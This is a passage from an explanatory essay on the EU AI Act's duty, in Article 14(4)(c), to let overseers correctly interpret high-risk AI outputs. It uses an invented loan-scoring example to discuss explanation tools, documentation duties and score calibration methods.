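# Interpretation tools for high-risk AI outputs under Article 14(4)(c) of the EU AI Act

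## The duty in Article 14(4)(c) and the rules around it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, though many of its rules start later. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, requires only disclosure for some systems, and places no duties on most. Its heaviest requirements fall on "high-risk" systems, which banks, hospitals, schools and police forces may use in decisions about people.

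The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so people must be able to supervise a system while it is in use and step in when something goes wrong. They can only do that if they understand its results. Article 14(4)(c) therefore requires whoever supplies a high-risk system to do so in a way that lets the people overseeing it correctly interpret its output. The provision is a single line, and most of its terms take their meaning from other parts of the Act.

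### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first concerns products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, which apply to goods from medical devices to lifts. As the European Commission reads Article 6, the AI system must either be such a product or be intended by its maker as a safety component of one, and the product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment before sale. A typical example is software that looks for tumours in scans and that hospitals buy as a medical device.

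In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, where Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and those articles may then apply less fully where such laws exist. Some manufacturers therefore cannot yet know whether Article 14 will apply to them in full.

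The second route to high-risk status depends on how a system is used. The areas listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. INNOQ's *Annex III* summary places credit scoring under essential services. That area also covers systems that determine who receives public benefits, which can significantly affect a person's livelihood, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

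A system in one of the areas listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour. A model that scores individual loan applicants does this, so it stays high-risk however small its part in the final decision.

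### Provider, deployer, overseer and output

Article 3 defines the Act's terms, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. One organisation can be both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. A bank that builds its own scoring model and runs it under its own name therefore has both sets of duties.

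The overseer is the natural person the deployer assigns to human oversight, such as the radiologist who reads the scan alongside the software or the loan officer who sees the score. The Act has no single noun for this person and uses the phrase "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

An output is what the system delivers. Article 3 mentions predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, which include scores, classifications and written text. An output need not settle a case, and much of human oversight happens between the output and the action taken on it. If a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 54%, for example, that figure is the output, and refusing the loan is the bank's action.

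### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14 first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a confidence figure beside each score, and can identify others for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of borderline cases.

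Paragraph 4 then sets out what overseers must be able to do. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, which has the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, the list runs from (a) to (e):

- (a) Overseers can properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and can monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
- (b) They remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.
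- (c) They can correctly interpret the output.
- (d) They can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They can intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or a similar procedure.

Point (c) reads "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output, taking into account, for example ...". Point (a) concerns the system in general, so a loan officer should know, for example, that the model is less accurate for self-employed applicants. Point (c) concerns the individual output, so the same officer should also understand what a result of 54% means for a particular applicant. The wording leaves room for argument about how much a provider must supply, because point (c) mentions the tools only as an example and the opening words of paragraph 4 qualify all five abilities with "as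 appropriate and proportionate".

The other points in Article 14(4) depend on point (c). An overseer who cannot tell what a score means can override it under point (d) but has no sound basis for deciding when to do so. Paragraph 5 adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

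### Information for the deployer: Article 13

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations in which overseers work, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

Several of the compulsory contents are directly relevant to interpretation. The instructions must state the accuracy that the deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it and the known circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, they must cover performance for specific groups of people. Where applicable, they must describe the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, and give deployers the information they need to interpret that output. Article 13(3)(d) also requires the instructions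 to describe the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14, including the technical measures that make outputs easier for deployers to interpret.

Article 13 requires information on how a system can explain its output only "where applicable", so it does not by itself force every system to have an explanation function. Article 13(3)(d) has no such qualifier, so if a provider relies on an interpretation tool to meet Article 14, the instructions must cover the tool. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, from aai-institute, gives engineers a practical mapping of explainability techniques to Article 13(1), to the two points on explaining and interpreting outputs, and to 13(3)(d).

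### Competent overseers: Article 26

Even when the provider supplies a well-designed display, the deployer chooses who uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also use the system according to the instructions and monitor its operation on that basis. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.

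Correct interpretation therefore depends on both the provider and the deployer. If the provider's instructions assume an overseer who understands probabilities and the bank assigns one who does not, that person may misread a sound display. Deployers remain free to organise their staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, so the provider cannot dictate whom the bank assigns, but it can describe the training overseers need to use its tool.

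The Digital Omnibus loosened the AI literacy rule in Article 4 of the Act. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures that support AI literacy, but need not guarantee a specific level in any individual. Article 26 did not change, so deployers must still ensure that the person overseeing a high-risk system has the necessary competence.

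A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law is deemed to meet the monitoring duty in Article 26(5), but it must still assign competent overseers.

### Explanations for affected people: Article 86

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions, such as a loan refusal, a separate right to an explanation. The deployer must give them clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights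 adverse.

The overseer needs to understand an output, usually before anyone acts on it, and the provider must make that possible. The affected person learns about a decision afterwards, from the deployer. If a bank refuses a loan partly on grounds that never entered the model, its explanation to the applicant has to cover those grounds, but an interpretation tool attached to the model cannot. The two audiences also need different things. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, whereas a loan officer first needs to know whether to trust the score.

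It is unclear how much Article 86 will add in practice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right.

### When the duty starts to apply

The duty in point (c) does not bind anyone yet. The original general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. The Digital Omnibus therefore postponed all the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I.

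The timetable has changed, but the wording of point (c) is the same as in 2024. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy has no insertions or deletions anywhere in Article 14.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the requirement that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, is out. The rest, including the work on human oversight, are still in development.

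If a provider placed a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore, in principle, use a scoring model from 2026 for years without point (c) applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so on its face the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. Its force before December 2027 is questionable, though, because the right concerns high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is postponed.

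### The credit example

Consider an invented loan-scoring model, simple enough to check by hand. A software company provides it, a bank deploys it and a loan officer oversees it. Its output is an estimate of the risk that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. The estimate starts at 5% for everyone. High debt adds 10 percentage points and a missed payment in the past adds 15. If an applicant has both, the model adds a further 20, and short employment adds 4. With D, M and S equal to 1 when high debt, a missed payment or short employment is present, and 0 when it is not, the rule is:

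risk (%) = 5 + 10 × D + 15 × M + 20 × D × M + 4 × S

The bank refuses any application with a score above 30%. Only eight combinations are possible:

| High debt | Missed payment | Short employment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 5% | loan |
| no | no | yes | 9% | loan |
| yes | no | no | 15% | loan |
| yes | no | yes | 19% | loan |
| no | yes | no | 20% | loan |
| no | yes | yes | 24% | loan |
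| yes | yes | no | 50% | refusal |
| yes | yes | yes | 54% | refusal |

Applicant A has all three problems. The sum is 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 4 = 54%, and the bank refuses the loan.

The model adds the extra 20 points only when debt and a missed payment occur together, so there is no obvious way to say how much of A's score is due to the debt. Real scoring models have many more inputs and combinations of this kind, and few people could work out their results by hand. The invented model is simple enough for anyone to do so, and then to compare an explanation of A's score with the arithmetic that produced it.

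### Four terms for explanations

The Act does not define the "interpretation tools" mentioned in point (c). Article 3 has no such definition in the 2024 text reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, and the Digital Omnibus did not add one. The working definitions below fit how the provision uses the words.

An *interpretation tool* is any method or display that helps an overseer understand what an output means, why the system gave it or how far to rely on it. For applicant A, the tool could show the loan officer, beside the score, that about half of past applicants with scores near 54% failed to repay.

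A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate method after the model has computed that output. For example, a program could remove the missed payment from A's file, run the model again and report that the score drops from 54% to 19%.

A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what the model's output depended on. "High debt and a missed payment together took A over the limit" is faithful because the model refuses applicants with both and nobody else.

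A *plausible explanation* looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. "A has not been in the job long enough" sounds like a normal reason to refuse a loan, but short employment accounts for only 4 of A's 54 points. A loan officer who believed it might advise A to come back after another year in the same job. A would then score 50%, and the bank would refuse the loan again.

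## What "correctly interpret" asks of a provider

The software company in the credit example could give the bank only a clear manual, or it could build a screen that shows the loan officer the reasons for each score. Point (c) doesn't list required features, so the company has to work out from the wording which of the two it must provide. Lawyers and computer scientists have given conflicting answers, partly because many of them were reading an earlier version of the text.

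### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission published its proposal for the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament then proposed amendments, and the institutions negotiated a joint text that Parliament approved in 2024. Several passages of paragraph 4 changed on the way, and three of the changes affect how overseers are to understand the system and its output:

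| | Commission proposal, 2021 | The Act today |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | oversight measures must enable people to do what follows "as appropriate to the circumstances" | the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Point (a) | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
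| Point (c) | "in particular the characteristics of the system and the interpretation tools and methods available" | "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available" |

In 2021, point (c) singled out the system's characteristics and the interpretation tools as things to take into account when judging whether people could interpret an output. The final text drops the characteristics and keeps the tools only as an example. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) already quotes the new wording from the version that Parliament approved.

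The change matters most to a provider that offers no interpretation tool. The words "in particular" would have required it to explain why it lacked one of the two things the law stressed. "For example" leaves room for other means, such as a plainer screen, a better manual or a training course. *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025), a short note on quality assurance for such tools, accordingly treats them as not strictly mandatory. But if a good method exists for a certain kind of system and a provider ignores it, a supervisory authority can still point out that tools are the only example the law gives.

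Removing the phrase "the characteristics of the system" probably changes little. Article 14(3) already ties oversight measures to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's characteristics.

The other two changes in the table also make the provider's task easier. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, attribute the move away from "fully understand" to Parliament, which had asked only for sufficient understanding. They see the change as a concession to practice, because a partly autonomous system can hardly be understood completely. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* likewise takes points (a) and (c) to require understanding the system's limits and reading its results correctly, but not grasping every detail.

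### The remaining words

The word "enabled" describes an ability. Griesel and Matschak conclude that a provider need only make correct interpretation possible, so a provider is not in breach if a tired loan officer misreads a clear display. But what is possible depends on the reader. Many scoring models work internally with log-odds, a logarithmic way of expressing a probability. A statistician might be able to interpret a score displayed in log-odds, but few loan officers could.

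Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to give due consideration to the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. Griesel and Matschak think this requirement is too easy to satisfy, since a reasonable guess seems to be enough. They argue that providers should fit their measures to the deployer's expected competence.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, also find two sides to point (c). They broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and identified the risks each one addresses. They matched point (c) to two risks, an output that lacks interpretability and an overseer who lacks skill or knowledge. A provider can remedy the first alone but needs the deployer's help with the second. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research did the classifying, so the result shows how technical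 staff may understand the duty but has little legal authority.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" adjusts how much a provider must do. Griesel and Matschak criticise the Act for not explaining these terms. They would weigh the application's risks and degree of automation, and they expect the demands to stay high in general because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Proportionality can also affect what kind of help is suitable. An officer who reviews each refusal has time to read the reasons for it, but someone monitoring a system that processes thousands of applications an hour may get more from a warning when the pattern of scores shifts.

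"Correctly" implies that an output has a right reading. If the manual never defines what the score measures, the officer can only guess. Interpretation tools can have the same problem. According to *Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems*, whatever a tool reports should correspond to a well-defined property of the system, but the outputs of many explanation methods do not.

The word "correctly" also means that a provider does not meet the duty just by making overseers feel well informed. Griesel and Matschak use the term "ersatz understanding" for believing that an explanation has made an AI decision clear when the explanation does not match how the system works.

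How often an overseer must interpret outputs correctly is an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when overseers understand a system's limits or recognise automation bias well enough. Those abilities are in points (a) and (b), but point (c) also lacks a clear standard.

"Available" is also ambiguous. It makes more sense to read it as the methods that exist in the field, as Griesel and Matschak do. If it meant only the tools that come with the system, a provider could avoid the requirement by supplying none. Griesel and Matschak doubt that lawmakers wanted to accept outdated technology, but concede that the wording might cover an old method that still leads to correct interpretations.

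### Meaning, reasons and reliance

A loan officer who sees "54%" beside applicant A's name can make three kinds of mistake. The officer may think the figure is the share of the loan the bank will lose, when it is the estimated chance that A fails to repay. The officer may understand the figure but be wrong about the reasons for it, perhaps blaming A's short employment, which barely raised it. Or the officer may understand both but misjudge how far to rely on the score, for instance by trusting it when A is self-employed and the model is known to be less accurate for self-employed people.

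Point (c) plainly covers what an output means, since nobody can interpret a number correctly without knowing what it stands for. In the 54% example, that includes knowing what counts as default, over what period and for which kind of applicant.

The Act treats reliance on an output separately from its interpretation. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output "and use it appropriately", which suggests that use is a further step. Article 14 covers over-reliance in point (b) and the power to disregard an output in point (d). The two still overlap, because a score that could easily be ten points higher or lower means something different from one that is accurate to a single point. An officer who doesn't know how precise the score is has not fully understood it.

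Whether the duty covers the reasons for an output is disputed, and the Act's wording does not settle the question. Article 13 refers separately to information relevant to *explaining* an output and information for *interpreting* it, which could suggest that interpreting requires less than explaining. In computer science, however, "interpretability" often refers to the reasons. The US standards institute NIST uses the term for both why a system made a decision and what the decision means to the user.

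Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) find in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably and never mentions explainable AI, the research field that develops methods for showing why models produce their outputs. In their view, the ambiguity creates a liability risk large enough to deter investment.

### The case for a duty to give reasons

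*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) bases its argument for such a duty on the overseer's task. It distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a system behaves overall, from local ones, which concern a single output. The proposed Act did not explicitly mention local explanations, but overseers have to evaluate individual results, and they will generally need a local explanation to understand a particular output. Providers would therefore probably find during their own risk assessment that they need some form of local explanation. The paper adds that local explanations help people contest decisions.

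Others base the duty on the text itself. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) reads point (c) as linking explainability to the obligation to design for human oversight. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) goes further and says that point (c) explicitly addresses explainable AI under the name "interpretation tools and methods".

All three works discuss the 2021 wording, which lawmakers later changed. The argument in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* depends on a phrase that they reduced to an example, but the argument about the overseer's task is less affected because it depends on the words "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", which remain in the Act.

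### The case for documentation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from the same draft. It argues that the proposal required transparency about how the system functions and produces its outputs, but arguably did not require explanations at all. Its main evidence is a recital (an introductory paragraph that helps in reading an EU law) stating that users should be able to interpret the output with the help of documentation and instructions for use.

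Panigutti and colleagues (2023) also analysed the Commission's proposal, in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. According to Schnurr, they argue that the Act does not mandate explainable AI methods and relies mainly on transparency, documentation and human oversight. The final wording supports this argument better than the proposal did, because its reference to tools is weaker.

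*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of this position. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote it for CERRE, a think tank on regulation. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, although the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

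Schnurr distinguishes broad interpretability, which means understanding how a system works in general, from narrow interpretability, which means understanding why it produced a certain output. He argues that good information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the Act, because people can use it to infer why the system gave a particular result. Providers could build on model cards, the short standardised descriptions of a model's purpose, training data and test results that many developers already publish, and add information about risks and the rest of the system.

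A provider would need a narrow method only when a risk cannot be reduced in any other way. Such a method is either a model simple enough for people to read directly or a post-hoc explanation. Schnurr wants guidelines or standards for each field of use to identify the cases that require one, based on whether the methods are feasible, how much they compromise accuracy and other goals, and whether they reduce the risk.

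Models that people can understand tend to be less accurate than the best opaque ones, though some researchers dispute this. Post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the model, and some methods give different explanations for the same case when run twice. There is also no agreed measure of interpretability, so there is no threshold for how much is enough. Where the reasons for an output are hard to provide, Schnurr suggests that stating how uncertain the output is may sometimes reduce the risk more effectively than explaining it.

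These are good reasons not to require an explanation method for every high-risk system, but weaker reasons to think that documentation lets an overseer infer the reasons for one output. Documentation would do so for the credit model if the manual included the formula. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, an officer might learn from the model card that the model is right 85% of the time and uses payment history, but still not know why this applicant scored 54%.

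The structure of Article 14(4) raises another problem, because point (a) already requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits. If information about those were always enough for point (c), point (c) would add little to point (a). Schnurr would have to answer that point (c) adds the meaning of the output, which is true, but the addition is small. His paper mainly analyses Article 13, where the distinction between the two points does not arise.

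### The Spanish supervisor's three measures

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), takes a more demanding view in its guide to human oversight. It reads point (c) as a duty to ensure that methods and tools exist that allow people to interpret the output correctly. To comply, it says, providers need to draw on measures from its companion guide on transparency, three above all:

- describe the system in stages, from the most global level to the most particular;
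- adapt the language to the people who use it;
- use counterfactuals, which state what change in the input would have changed the output.

AESIA illustrates how to adapt language to the audience with a system that predicts social exclusion and grants aid to families. The staff responsible for the aid should learn in ordinary language whether they are following the aid policy, how accurate the predictions have been and how consistently the system treats similar families. Technicians get the same information in technical terms. Families should learn why they received a certain amount, or why the system turned them down and under what conditions it would have accepted them (a counterfactual explanation in everyday words).

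Adapted language mostly protects against misunderstanding what an output means, while counterfactuals and descriptions at the level of the single output address the reasons for it. A provider that followed all three measures would therefore have to supply something close to the local explanations that Schnurr considers necessary only in some fields. The guide covers over-reliance separately, under point (b), with a forced-error mode and training.

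The guide is not binding, and it goes further than the Act by presenting the three measures as necessary. Still, it comes from an authority, so a provider that sells in Spain would be unwise to ignore it. AESIA announced an update once the Digital Omnibus had passed, but the Omnibus did not change Article 14, so it gives no reason to revise this part.

Adapted language is also the least controversial of the three. The *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is based on the 2021 proposal and applies point (c) to software that identifies students in need of support. It recommends outputs that people without technical training understand immediately, with psychometric results put into plain language. It also recommends that the dashboard show which data the system used, the limits of those data and how the system builds an output from them, and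 that teachers learn what support each level of risk leads to. These recommendations are compatible with Schnurr's position and don't need a special explanation method.

### Three cases

Suppose first that the software company delivers the credit score with excellent documentation but no explanation of individual results. The manual defines default, reports how often applicants at each score level failed to repay, and lists the groups for which the model is less accurate. Schnurr would generally accept this. AESIA would object to the lack of counterfactuals, and *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* would suggest that the officer cannot properly evaluate an individual refusal.

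On the wording alone, the company has a respectable case, because the officer knows what the score means and the law mentions tools only as an example. But the word "available" weakens that case here. The credit model is a one-line formula, and the company could show each applicant's sum on the screen at almost no cost, so it would have trouble arguing that leaving the sum out was appropriate and proportionate. A company would be in a much stronger position if its model had no comparably simple and reliable explanation.

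Suppose a hospital system marks a scan as "suspicious" and lays a heat map over it, with bright colours on the areas that supposedly drove the result. The map is convincing because the colours sit where a radiologist would look, but the provider has never tested whether the model depended on those areas.

Unlike the software company, this provider supplies an interpretation tool. But the duty is to enable *correct* interpretation, and the provider has no evidence that its map does so. The map may be faithful, but it may also lead the radiologist to trust a result that the model based on something irrelevant, such as a mark left by the scanner. Schnurr considers inaccurate but plausible explanations particularly problematic, because people adapt their decisions to them and carry the effect over to later cases.

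*Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* would require the provider to state what the map shows, how accurate it is and how it can fail. A provider that cannot do so would be better off removing the map and relying on sound documentation. It would then face the same objections as the software company, but would no longer offer a possible source of error as an aid to interpretation.

In the third case, the loan officer understands the score but not the reasons for it. The officer knows that about half of past applicants who scored near 54% failed to repay, knows which applicants the model works badly for, and feels free to overrule it. Who is responsible for the missing knowledge depends on why the officer lacks it. If the company supplied clear reasons suited to an ordinary loan officer but the bank never trained its staff to read them, the company has enabled correct interpretation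 and the bank has a problem under Article 26.

If the company supplied no reasons, whether the officer interprets the score correctly depends on what the officer does with it. Suppose the officer sees 54%, notices the missed payment in A's file, and concludes that the real risk must be higher. The officer has misread the output, because the model already counted the missed payment. The company can prevent this mistake by listing the model's inputs in the manual and on the screen. The officer needs to know this much about the reasons to understand what the score means, so even a narrow reading of point (c) should include it.

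The officer may also be able to correct the file. If A's missed payment is a clerical error, the right score is 19% and A should get the loan. The officer can check three inputs in a few minutes without knowing which one mattered most, but nobody will check three hundred, and an officer who cannot see which entries drove the score is unlikely to find the error. It becomes harder for a provider to argue that a well-documented score is enough as the number of inputs grows and as catching such errors becomes a larger part of the overseer's job.

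## Confidence scores and uncertainty estimates

In the last of the three cases, the loan officer knew that about half of past applicants with scores near 54% had failed to repay. A provider can tell an officer this only if someone has followed up real applicants and counted how many failed to repay. Schnurr suggests uncertainty estimates where reasons are hard to supply, but these estimates can also be wrong or mean something other than they seem to. An officer who trusts a wrong percentage misreads the score, even if the screen presents it clearly.

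### Scores that are not probabilities

Many models output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but only ranks cases. If the software company halved every score in the credit example, riskier applicants would still score higher than safer ones, but A's 54% would become 27% and the bank would grant the loan.

Developers often judge a model only by how well it ranks people. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving all the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is no evidence that about 54% of the people given a score of 54% have the outcome.

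Developers often give rare cases extra weight in training so that the model doesn't neglect them. This distorts the model's scores but barely changes how it ranks cases. If the weights make both groups count equally, a person with exactly average risk of an outcome that affects 5.7% of people gets a score of about 50%. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, built models to recognise who has had a heart attack, using a US health survey of 442,067 people, of whom 5.7% had had one. The weighted models' scores were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. When the researchers retrained two of the models without weights, the error fell to about 0.3 and 0.2 points.

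*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) attributes the same fault in ranking scores partly to training on a reduced sample of the data. LinkedIn converts the scores into probabilities in a separate step.

Numerical scores from language models can be even harder to interpret. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models screen 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs. Each model gave a shortlist decision and, separately, a suitability score from 0 to 100. The score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. A recruiter who sees a score of 60 therefore can't tell whether it is a recommendation without knowing which model produced it.

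### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of applicants with a 20% default score should default. Checking calibration requires past cases with known outcomes. A bank has few of these for high scores because it refuses those applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid. To check high scores, it needs data from loans made before it applied its score limit, or from a small number of loans granted regardless of score.

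*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) describes how a hiring platform in Mexico deals with this problem. Employers new to the platform first hire as usual. The new workers take the platform's personality test, and the employer records who is still there after 90 days. The platform starts scoring applicants only after that. These records still leave out the applicants whom the employer's usual process rejected.

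Suppose the bank in the credit example has records of 1,000 borrowers from before it used the model, and the software company scores them all. The assumption that about half of those near 54% default turns out to be wrong:

| Group | Borrowers | Average score | Defaulted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores around 54% | 200 | 54% | 70 (35%) | 19 points |
| Lower scores | 800 | 15% | 136 (17%) | 2 points |

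The model overstates the risk of people like A by 19 percentage points. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses such a table into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − r_b|

N is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in group b, s_b is that group's average score, and r_b is the share of the group that had the outcome. The vertical bars mean that a gap counts as positive in either direction, and Σ sums over the groups. Here the result is 0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.4 points.

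That figure does not show the 19-point error in the group that the bank refuses. An even weaker test, which *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls average calibration, compares only the mean score with the overall rate. In the example these are 22.8% and 20.6%, which look reasonably close. A provider that wants officers to read high scores correctly should therefore publish the table as well as the summary.

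The size of the ECE also depends on how the provider measures it. Most models produce many different scores, so developers sort cases into groups by score, often ten. According to *V-ECE* (2026), this usual estimate is biased, tending to be too high, and requires choosing the number of groups. Small groups are one reason for the bias. If only ten applicants score 54%, the default rate among them can be 50% or 60% but never 54%, so even a perfectly calibrated score shows a gap.

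In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note that estimating the true calibration error with guaranteed accuracy requires assumptions about the data. They propose comparing cases with neighbouring scores instead of sorting cases into groups. A provider that reports an expected calibration error (ECE) should at least state how many cases and groups it used.

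### Recalibration on held-out data

A provider can correct the scores without retraining the model. It compares scores with outcomes for cases it kept out of training, then fits a conversion from old scores to new ones. It can't rely on the training cases because models usually fit their training data too well. In the credit example, the conversion would turn 54% into about 35%. The bank would still refuse A, but the officer would see that the case is fairly close to the 30% limit.

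Platt scaling and isotonic regression are common methods for calibrating confidence scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases. It can correct more kinds of distortion than Platt scaling but needs more data, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives 200 cases as the minimum.

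Both methods can reduce the error a great deal, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues found with isotonic regression and *CredWise* (2026) found with an S-shaped curve for a credit model. Alidaee and colleagues used Platt scaling for the Mexican platform's predictions of who would stay for 90 days. Their figures are average gaps over ten equally large groups, which makes them comparable to an ECE:

| Use | Source | Error before | Error after |
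|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack screening | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 23 to 29 points | 0.5 points or less |
| Credit default | *CredWise* | 28.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Staying in a job, employer A | Alidaee and colleagues | 8.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Staying in a job, employer B | Alidaee and colleagues | 8.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Staying in a job, employer C | Alidaee and colleagues | 6.3 points | 3.8 points |

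The remaining errors in credit and hiring are large enough to change decisions. If a bank refuses loans to applicants whose predicted default risk is above 30%, an error of six points can lead it to make the wrong decision.

A calibrated score can also be nearly useless. *CredWise* reports a Brier score of 0.127 for the recalibrated credit model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Giving every applicant the average default rate of about 16% would have scored 0.133. That score would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but it wouldn't have helped an officer tell applicants apart.

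Recalibration is also specific to the people whose records the provider used. Each of the three employers' models ranked that employer's workers well (AUC 0.86 to 0.91) but was no better than chance for workers at the other two (AUC 0.47 to 0.51). A provider that sells one hiring tool to many deployers can't assume that a check at one of them holds for the rest.

The group of cases being scored can change even within one organisation. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) examined an advertising system that filters candidates in several steps. The same model's calibration error was below 2 points when it produced its scores, but about 8 points among the candidates that reached the final step. The same could happen at a bank whose loan officers see only applications that have passed an earlier check, in which case the provider needs to test the scores on those applications.

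Some fields lack a clear outcome against which to calibrate confidence scores. In recruitment, it is easy to count how many hires stay for 90 days, but Schnurr points out that it is unclear from whose perspective one would judge whether a candidate was the right choice. A percentage labelled "suitability" therefore cannot be compared with an observed frequency, and the provider should not present it as a probability.

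### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty from lack of data

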